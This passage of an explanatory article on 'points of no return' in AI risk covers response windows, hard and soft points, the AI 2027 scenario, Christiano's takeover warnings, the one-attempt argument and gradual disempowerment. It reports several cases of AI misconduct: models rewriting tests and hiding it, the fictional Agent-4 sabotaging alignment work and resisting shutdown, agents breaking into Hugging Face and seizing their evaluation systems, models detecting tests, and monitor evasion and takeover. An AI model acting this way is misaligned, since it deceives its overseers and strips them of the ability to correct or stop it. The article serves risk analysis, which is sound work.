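# Near-term points of no return in AI risk: the decisions and sudden changes after which people could no longer respond

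## What a point of no return is

In the study of risk from artificial intelligence, a point of no return is the moment after which a given group, with given means, can no longer substantially reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe may come years later, and people may notice nothing when the point passes. Aviators used the phrase in much the same sense, for the point on a long flight after which an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to turn back.

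"Catastrophe" here means a lasting outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but have lost both their influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Even an enormous disaster does not meet this standard if enough survives to rebuild. Handing decisions to machines does not meet it either, as long as people can still take the decisions back and have something to replace the machines. Much of the argument about points of no return concerns permanence. The paper requires separate evidence for an initial failure, its spread, the breakdown of a safeguard and the loss of any means of recovery, and does not treat proof of one as proof of the next.

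### How companies make and use frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first and longest stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training software adjusts it towards what scores well. Both stages adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter is called an open-weight model. Companies often use a new model for their own work before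 the public has access to it, which is called internal deployment. That work can include writing the software for the next model. Companies give much of this work to agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

Several terms recur in the literature on AI risk. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and alignment is the effort to prevent this. Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though authors define it differently.

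### Too late before any takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, set out the idea in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argued that the deadline that matters is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which might come years before milestones such as the deployment of a superhuman AGI. He had often explained this in conversations about careers. People asked him how many years remained before powerful AI so they could judge whether a long course of training would be useful in time, and they mistakenly, in his view, took the deadline to be the day AI systems held political power.

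Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, one developer has a superhuman agent still confined to its own computers. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy theirs, and only another unaligned system could oppose an unaligned one. He considers the outcome already settled, even though the AI conquest might take years.

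In the second, many weak and narrow AI systems, rather than a single powerful one, have spread through the economy. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money depends on the technology that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow it or keep it out of positions of power. The people who wanted to act wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

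In the third example, AI is good at persuasion but little else yet. Ideological factions with more money and data have used it so heavily that governments and AI projects can no longer consider the risk fairly. Kokotajlo added that the people hoping to reduce the risk might themselves fall apart as a community, or get worse at finding the truth. For this example to happen, the tools would have to make factional conflict and public reasoning far worse than they already are, since both have long been bad and governments have still managed to act.

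In the first case people lose the time to persuade competitors, in the second they lose political strength, and in the third they lose the capacity to reason together. No AI system has yet seized anything in any of these cases.

Kokotajlo presented this as an application of a remark by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on threats to humanity's survival. In a March 2020 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put the chance that humanity would fail to get through the century with its potential intact at one in six. He counted a climate past the point of no return as such a failure, even if its worst effects were still to come, because he thought people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it". His clearest example was an asteroid, for which the critical date is the last one on which people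 could have launched a mission to deflect it or begun to store enough food to survive the impact. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens on that date, because humanity loses its potential then, even though the deaths come later.

In the same interview, Ord put the total risk for the century at about one in three if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. His lower figure of one in six allowed for the efforts he expected people to make while they still could, which would halve the risk.

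*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a wider and more conditional definition. It defines the point of no return as the point after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Either the AI could eliminate humanity at once, or AI systems control so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to leave the path to that outcome. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes less than three years after AGI, a 50% chance of less than ten years and a 75% chance of less than fifty, but calls these figures hand-waving.

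His "if" means that humanity could pass the point and come to no harm, because the AI systems past it turned out to have decent aims. Alexander thinks this is the more likely result. Given the effort companies now make on safety, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AI systems past the point would want to eliminate the human population. His estimate would be 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives required. After a point of no return, therefore, people can no longer correct mistakes, but this leads to disaster only if there is a mistake they needed to correct.

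### Whose point, and with what means

When users of the forum LessWrong later reviewed Kokotajlo's essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Zack Davis objected in the discussion that it treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it is a fact about somebody's plans. He gave the example of a falling 1-kilogram ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. In his example, the only means is a net that holds as long as the ball's momentum stays below *X* kilogram-metres per second. (Davis wrote "force", but his calculation only works with momentum.) A ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 of these units every second, so the net will fail after *X*/9.8 seconds. If *X* is 9.8, the point of no return comes one second after the drop, and a net twice as strong delays it to two seconds. Because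 the date depends on the net, nobody could work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had been surprised to learn that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometre across, and is about a thousand times harder to deflect. Those methods would fail against the larger asteroid however early they were launched. A group relying on stored grain to survive the impact may still be years away from its point of no return for the same asteroid.

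Kokotajlo accepted the substance of the objection and answered that his definition had specified a "we" from the start. The point of no return is relative to a group of people, or even one person, with some present influence over the future that could shrink drastically. Davis was not satisfied, and argued that real influence is lost through countless events, so a pessimist should think that most of it was lost long ago, including some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on aligning machines. Davis thought it would be surprising if such a complicated history contained a single event where it all went wrong. Kokotajlo replied that he measured the loss from the influence a group has now. Even if the group had far more five years ago, its point of no return comes when it loses most of the little that remains.

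That reply keeps the idea coherent, but it means that a group that has lost nine-tenths of its influence still has a point of no return ahead of it. Two groups, or one group asked in two different years, can also truthfully name different dates. The date depends just as much on which means people may count. Another participant in the discussion observed that if they may count anything they could physically do, the point never comes, since somebody could always type out the program of a safe and powerful AI. A claim that the world is nearing a point of no return is therefore vague unless its author names the group, its means and the harm in question. Kokotajlo conceded at the end of the essay that influence might vanish gradually over several years, and that the process might already have begun. Davis objected that this should have been the main picture, with the single day as a rough approximation.

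### Hard and soft points

Gabriel Alfour's *AI timelines and points of no return* (2025) distinguishes between hard and soft points of no return. A hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. A soft one comes when people will not want to turn them off, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military, relations between states or people's love lives. Alfour holds that the soft point gets too little attention, is roughly as hard to come back from as the hard one, and will quite likely come first. Kokotajlo's second example, in which money defeats every attempt to slow down, fits the soft kind, as does much of what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

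Elsewhere Alfour defined the soft point slightly differently, as the point when people could still turn the systems off in theory but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". One reader questioned how a lack of political will could be a point of no return, since political will comes and goes. The reader suggested some ways it might return, none of them pleasant or certain to work. China's leader might decide that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had to be stopped, and bring the country into line behind him. Mass unemployment might lead voters to elect opponents of AI, though the reader conceded that four years between elections is a very long time at the current pace of AI development.

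Alfour answered that he had written unclearly. He meant a condition in which governments and institutions have become so captive that no independent will to govern remains, not a period in which nobody happens to want regulation. This meets the objection but makes the claim harder to prove, because a lack of political interest in a given year is no evidence of such a condition. Anyone who claims that the soft point has passed has to show what would keep the will to govern from returning. For example, a state might be unable to collect taxes or defend itself without AI systems, or regulators might depend on the firms they regulate for information.

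By that standard, readers offered only weak evidence that we have already passed a soft point of no return. One asserted, without support, that it had clearly happened. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because the public liked it. The episode does show that people's attachment to a system can change a decision to switch it off. But this was a commercial decision about a single product, and OpenAI remained free to decide either way.

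### The response window

Both kinds of point come down to a comparison of times. The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of a danger and the moment it can no longer be undone. Call its length *W*. Within it a group has to notice the sign and understand it, which takes a time *d*; settle on what to do, which takes *e*; and carry the decision out until it has effect, which takes *a*. Response is possible only if

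*d* + *e* + *a* < *W*.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a prompt response may still be the wrong one. It also sets the group's point of no return, which is the last day the group can recognise the danger and still act in time. That day is *W* − *e* − *a*, counted from the first sign, and it always comes before the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose an electricity company has handed control of its network to AI agents. On day 0 the agents begin making small unapproved changes to the control software, which appear in the logs. By day 60 the changes will reach the backup controls, and the human operators will no longer be able to take the network back, so *W* is 60 days. Engineers review the logs once a month and need five days to confirm a finding, so *d* is 35 days at worst. The board then takes 14 days to decide. Returning to manual control takes another 21 days, because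 the company has let most of its operators go and must recall and retrain them. The total is 70 days, ten more than the company has. Its point of no return is day 25 (60 − 14 − 21), when the power is still on and nobody at the company knows anything is wrong, and the engineers don't confirm the problem until day 35.

Two reforms could have saved it. The company could have reviewed the logs every week, which would have cut *d* to 12 days. Or the board could have issued a standing order for the engineers to begin the return to manual control as soon as they confirmed such a change, which would have cut *e* to two days. The table gives the results for the original window and for one half as long, in case more capable agents made the same changes in 30 days.

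| Log review | Decision | Days needed | Window of 60 days | Window of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Board | 35 + 14 + 21 = 70 | 10 days too late | 40 days too late |
| Monthly | Standing order | 35 + 2 + 21 = 58 | 2 days to spare | 28 days too late |
| Weekly | Board | 12 + 14 + 21 = 47 | 13 days to spare | 17 days too late |
| Weekly | Standing order | 12 + 2 + 21 = 35 | 25 days to spare | 5 days too late |

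Either reform is enough for the longer window, but even both together are not enough for the shorter one. The company would also have to shorten the 21 days, most obviously by keeping a trained crew on standby. A regulator is in a worse position. If it needs 45 days to issue an order and the company needs another 21 to obey, it is too late even when somebody informs it on day 0. Its point of no return came before the first sign of trouble, and only rules made in advance, such as a duty to review the logs weekly, could have helped.

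The example assumes that the length of the window is known, but people facing a real danger would have to guess *W*, and could pass their point of no return while believing they had months left. The window may also shrink abruptly in a step change, which is a large rise in risk that happens too quickly for institutions to react, whatever the pace of the underlying trend.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem in terms of a capability–control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. They write it as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), and warn that no agreed scale exists for either quantity. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but this does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may still have some margin,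 and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Days are easier to measure than either quantity. With weekly reviews and a decision by the board, the electricity company could let its agents become somewhat faster every year and remain safe until the window fell to 47 days.

### Candidate points

*W* ends when something cannot be undone, which can mean two things. The philosophers Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation irreversible when restoring the cause to its earlier state does not reverse the effect. Sometimes nothing else can reverse it either, as when a patient has died or a letter has burned. In other cases, people can reverse the effect some other way. Publishing an AI model's weights is close to the first kind, because taking down the download page does not remove the copies already made. The second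 kind would include people across an economy forgetting how to work without AI. Switching the systems off would not bring their skills back, but years of training might.

The essay *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* uses a white cloth to argue for keeping options open. The cloth's owner can dye it black on any day but can make it white again only with much more work. The same reasoning favors waiting before releasing a model. But some options for dealing with AI expire while people wait, as the electricity company's did, so waiting is not always the safe course. The candidates below therefore include inaction as well as deliberate steps.

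| Candidate point | Who decides | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training run | The developer's leadership | Anything the model does through its tools during training; the developer can still delete the weights |
| Putting a new model to work on AI research | The developer's leadership | The model's influence on its successors, and response time lost to faster progress |
| Release of the weights | The developer's leadership | The spread of copies to computers that the developer cannot reach |
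| Theft or escape of the weights | A thief or the AI system; the developer decides only how well to guard them | The existence of copies in unknown hands, or in nobody's |
| Inaction after a warning event (an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to prompt a response) | Company leaders and governments | The loss of the time and public attention that the event had provided |
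| Dependence too deep to reverse | No single body; many firms, public agencies and users | The loss of skills, staff and fallback systems, except by slow rebuilding |

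## The view that a few decisions could soon end the chance to respond

Some researchers expect that the last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe will pass within a few years, and that a handful of people will decide the outcome, possibly in one meeting. The core of their reasoning predates current models. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, starts from the premise that companies develop AI by trial and error, without understanding its inner workings. Karnofsky sees a substantial risk that very powerful AI systems built this way would develop unintended aims, deceive and overpower people in pursuit of them, and eventually take over. He uses "aim" to mean only a state of the world that a system calculates and plans towards, as a chess program plays for checkmate.

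People who think the danger is close add claims about speed and about who decides. The whole argument then has five premises:

1. Capability will rise so fast that within a few years some AI systems could defeat any human attempt to control them.
2. Training will give some of these systems aims that their developers did not intend.
3. A capable system with such aims will have reason to hide them until people can no longer stop it.
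4. A few people in companies and governments will decide whether to go on using it.
5. Competition will push those people to continue while the evidence against the system is still ambiguous.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, all five together have about a 33% chance. At 90% each, the chance is 59%. A reader can therefore find every premise likely and still think the conclusion less likely than not. Even so, a one-in-three chance of losing control of the future would be alarming.

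Holders of the view support the second premise with the behavior of current models. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in an interview with Persuasion, *Nate Soares*. Users ask an AI to solve a programming problem, and it alters the tests so that a bad solution passes. When they object, it admits the mistake, then does the same thing again and hides it. Soares infers that the system in some sense knows what its users want and does something else. He blames this on developers growing these systems rather than designing them. The example rests on users' reports and shows cheating within one task, which doesn't require a larger aim that lasts across tasks and extends to keeping power.

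The third premise rests mostly on logic. If developers see an unwanted aim, they will retrain the model to remove it, so concealment would help a model achieve almost any aim. But the model must be able to tell when people are watching. Alice Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that models can already recognise a test, and that they adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

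Developers can use other AI systems to catch the deception. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats this as a race, in which more capable AI is better at both evading monitors and building them. If the monitors fall behind, people lose the tools they need to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable. The essay leaves open which side gains more from each advance, but the third premise holds only if the evaders win.

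### The vote in *AI 2027*

The fourth and fifth premises are easiest to follow in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI agents to build the next. By the middle of 2027, agents do most of the company's research, and progress is ten times as fast as before. The company then builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind.

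OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when the researchers add random noise to its internal calculations, as though it had been sabotaging the work and the noise had disrupted the sabotage. Simple probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands these results. The company's leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could give China the lead. After someone leaks the findings to the press, the decision passes to an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

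In the story's "race" ending, the Committee votes six to four to continue after some quick retraining that makes the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims. The successor wins the government's trust, directs a huge robot manufacturing program, and in 2030 kills humanity with biological weapons. By the definition Kokotajlo gave in 2020, the point of no return comes years before anyone dies, at or soon after a vote that two members could have reversed by changing sides.

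In the "slowdown" ending, the Committee cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, which forces them to write to one another in English. Investigators confirm that Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The United States concentrates its computing power in one project, outside researchers join the alignment work, and OpenBrain goes back to models whose written reasoning people can check. It uses these models to build a superintelligence that obeys the Committee. Humanity survives, and a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history.

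AI 2027 states that its goal is to predict accurately, and it recommends neither ending. It also acknowledges that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. One reader objected that Agent-4 is responsible for OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it should notice preparations to cut its memory and prevent them. One author called this a good objection and answered that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics, or that the Committee might act out of its sight. He allowed that the objection might simply make the slowdown ending less plausible.

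A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, changes both conditions that had favored the Committee. OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind it, and Agent-4 resists the shutdown. A company with a two-month lead could complete a six-week investigation and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead would lose first place unless its leaders persuaded their rivals to wait.

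The scenario is limited as evidence, as any story is, because the safety team's findings, the company's lead and the Committee's vote were all chosen for the story. It does show that the five premises can fit together without anyone behaving stupidly or wickedly. It also gives readers specific things to look for, such as a safety team whose best evidence is a strange result in a noise test.

### How the authors' dates moved

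The title of *AI 2027* made many readers think the authors were confident about that year. According to COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a roughly 50% chance that 2027 would end without even a superhuman coder, the scenario's first big milestone. By mid-2025 his median date had moved to about 2030.

It has since moved back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

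Much of the change came from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do them. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the length of the tasks he assumed an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This second change is a judgement about what the milestone requires, and measurements of existing models can't settle it.

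The same update found that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the 30 months from publication to the Committee's meeting in October 2027 would become 46, putting the meeting in early 2029. This conversion is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as agents take over the research, and a delay in reaching that stage need not slow what follows.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

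Christiano is one of the few people the fourth premise is about. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, speaking for himself.

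Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought a takeover would probably kill many people, but he would consider it the end of human self-determination even if nobody died.

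He said that any number he gave for the risk was a subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no set of similar past events from which to calculate it. He would expect "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they will not go that fast. He called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but gave no number for that case. He said that much of the danger lies more than a year away, but that there is meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months.

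Christiano was more specific when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the coming year in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He said the risk of takeover looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them much. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that one built within the year without a slowdown would have a more than 30% chance of taking over by the year's end. That is compatible with his coin-flip estimate.

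His figures had sounded lower in September. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he then put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The change may be smaller than it looks, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, and he may not have meant quite the same event. He did become more worried about speed. By November he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration of AI progress from about 50% to about two thirds, though he considered the data weak.

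80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, wrote in its introduction that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government "as early as next year", and might succeed. Christiano's argument for such an early date starts with AI systems that do AI research. Infobae reports that the best systems went from doing fewer than 2% of jobs acceptably to about 40% in a year on a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. This led him to ask, "what if the same thing happened in machine learning?", as quoted in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by a shortage of computing power, but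 companies are also investing far more in automating it.

The benchmark result was measured, but the comparison with a decade of mathematics is his own impression and would depend heavily on how one counts theorems. He also cites three METR researchers who spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data. By his account, they reached a similar conclusion about the speed of progress but could not publish the results. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the data fit a rough doubling of the pace over the last 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought the METR findings were what anyone following the public benchmarks would have expected.

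Faster research could give the world billions of agents that think more quickly than people and outperform the best of them at nearly everything. Christiano argues that these agents could turn against human control because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning produces models that seek high scores, and some learn to get them by cheating or manipulating people. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In a conflict with a government, a group of agents with these habits would have advantages including skill at hacking, persuasion and designing new weapons. Gibbs adds from the second lecture that the group could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another.

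His main evidence was the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information about the test. The agents gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but the main missing steps were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and would then look for ways to get past it.

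The argument depends mostly on those two steps. The attack is strong evidence that agents will break rules and invade other people's systems to get a score, but much weaker evidence about what they would do afterward. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harm from such incidents so far as very small, and says that much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might do irreversible harm. He suggested to Patel that humanity might struggle to recover from a similar incident involving "GPT-10", his name for a far stronger future model.

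Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely shares Christiano's alarm, thinks many people will disagree with Christiano on this point. An AI might take its reward and lose interest in controlling anything further. It might judge that trying to take more control is too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. Christiano would reply that a system that has seized its scoring process has a reason to protect it, chiefly from the people who want to take it back. That reply works for a system that cares about its future scores. Experiments could help to show whether training produces such a system or one that cares only about its current task.

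Christiano would rather slow down now than count on doing so later. He told Patel that AI companies do not guard their models well enough. If a company built a very powerful model and withheld it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that the model would leak or be stolen, and the company's restraint would then no longer slow the technology. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice trouble in time. If he is right, a plan to continue for now and stop at the first clear sign of danger depends on abilities that nobody yet has.

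### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and builders make the next one differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method will not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

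Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, systems are too weak to kill everyone or escape correction, so researchers can watch them misbehave and try again. The second begins once a system could succeed if it tried. Every method for making it safe must be in place by then, but researchers can have tested those methods only on the weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repair. They add that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a probe, would look for flaws in its engineers' work.

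Part of the argument is true almost by definition, since if some AI system will one day be able to defeat humanity, there must be a first one. People disagree about how much researchers can learn beforehand. If capability grows in small steps and each system closely resembles the last, researchers would reach the first dangerous system with years of experience of ones nearly as strong, and might reasonably expect methods that worked at every earlier step to work again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that experience to mislead researchers, because the important change is in the system's situation, from being unable to defeat humanity to being able to. A system that can't win has reason to behave well whatever its aims, so researchers can learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do once it can win.

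The incidents of 2026 fit either reading. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July. They also cite Patel's description of a series of secret AI "civilizations" over the summer, each wiped out before the next began. People regained control each time. According to the one-attempt argument, these recoveries are weak evidence about the future because they all happened before superintelligence. But the same reasoning would discount any success short of superintelligence, so no number of recoveries could be strong evidence against the argument. It has to be judged on its claims about how aims form and why a misaligned system would hide them.

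Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Christiano about what would help. Christiano thinks precautions could lower the risk considerably, while they think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should prevent anyone from building it. The one-attempt argument supports great caution about the first such system, but it does not by itself show that a first attempt would nearly always fail.

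### Warnings of a single year

In the autumn of 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act before it was too late, Common Dreams reports. In July 2025, he had estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

The two figures could both be right, since a law might have to come long before the harm it prevents. But Hinton has also shortened his estimate of when the technology will arrive, and he attributes the change to Christiano. In remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, he said he used to frighten people by telling them AI might become smarter than them within ten years, and then he heard Christiano say it could happen in the next 18 months. His alarm is evidence that an eminent scientist finds Christiano persuasive,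 but it is not an independent estimate.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November post that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will matter greatly. Common Dreams described this as a warning of a point of no return. Wang expected coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves, and said the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He was implicitly reacting to news that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had yet verified the proof.

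Wang gave no probability and did not explain why the coming year in particular should be decisive. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the post but noted that Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. The warning could still be true, but the omission fits the fifth premise, that people who see the danger keep building because their competitors do.

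Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang rejected a 10% risk figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Christiano would concede that no scientific method produces such a number, but that is no reason to prefer a low one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, sees grave risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons but no credible route to human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. According to the same report, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

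These people are often forecasting different events, so their dates are hard to compare directly.

| Who | What is forecast | Date or chance | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Published model and trend data, with personal judgement of the threshold |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | The same model, with different settings |
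| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year | Detailed argument; the number is a personal judgement |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Over 10% within a decade | Personal judgement |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Death of all humans if anyone builds superintelligence | No date | Detailed argument |
| Hinton, autumn 2026 | End of Congress's chance to act | "Maybe a year" | Assertion, with shorter timelines taken partly from Christiano |
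| Wang, November 2026 | A decisive period for humanity's future | The next year | Assertion |

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and measurements, but their median dates for an automated coder are two years apart. Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive before either of those dates, though an automated coder would be a much less capable system. His view may differ from theirs partly because their forecasts date from April, before the attack on Hugging Face and October's mathematical results.

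The shortest forecasts will be tested first, but the test may be weak. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If the year passes without it, a reader who began evenly divided between his estimate and a sceptic's 2% should still give his about a 40% chance of having been the better one, because he too thought superintelligence would probably not arrive that soon.

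## The view that control is lost gradually

Most of the forecasts in the last section concern whether an event, such as a takeover, happens by a certain date. Other researchers think people could lose control for good without any such event. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In their account, no AI system has to seize power or plan to. People hand over work and decisions bit by bit, usually for sensible reasons, and eventually can't take them back. A catalogue of risk pathways, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or defining event. This process could end at what Alfour calls a soft point of no return, when people could still switch the systems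 off but won't do so.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people would lose control only if they lost the practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can delegate decisions to AI without losing control, as long as they can take those decisions back. A country that lets AI run its hospitals keeps control of them if its parliament can change how they run.

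### Why institutions might stop serving people

Employers pay wages because they need workers, and governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A song or a political idea spreads only if people take it up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove much of this need for people. In the economy, it would replace human labour and then human decision-makers. In culture, AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might exploit people's weaknesses. The state could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation.

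Each change would make the others harder to resist. People with less income can spend less on politics, and a state that doesn't need their labour has less reason to protect their income. If AI also shapes what people believe, they may find it harder to organise, or may come to favour handing over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to stop this, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

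The same links could also protect people. Voters who still have power can defend their incomes, and people with money can pay for culture they like. Most democracies start from roughly that position, so something has to push them out of it, most likely competition. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply loses customers, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't.

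*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might become permanent inside a government. AI makes human deliberation look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more. With less practice, their skills decline until they can't challenge the AI's decisions. The paper argues for this sequence but doesn't measure it. The last step is the least certain, because people can relearn skills if they have time and someone to teach them.

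Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a formal model of why delegation is hard to reverse. An organisation sends its tasks to whichever person or system scores highest on

*U* = *q*/*c* + *ηm*,

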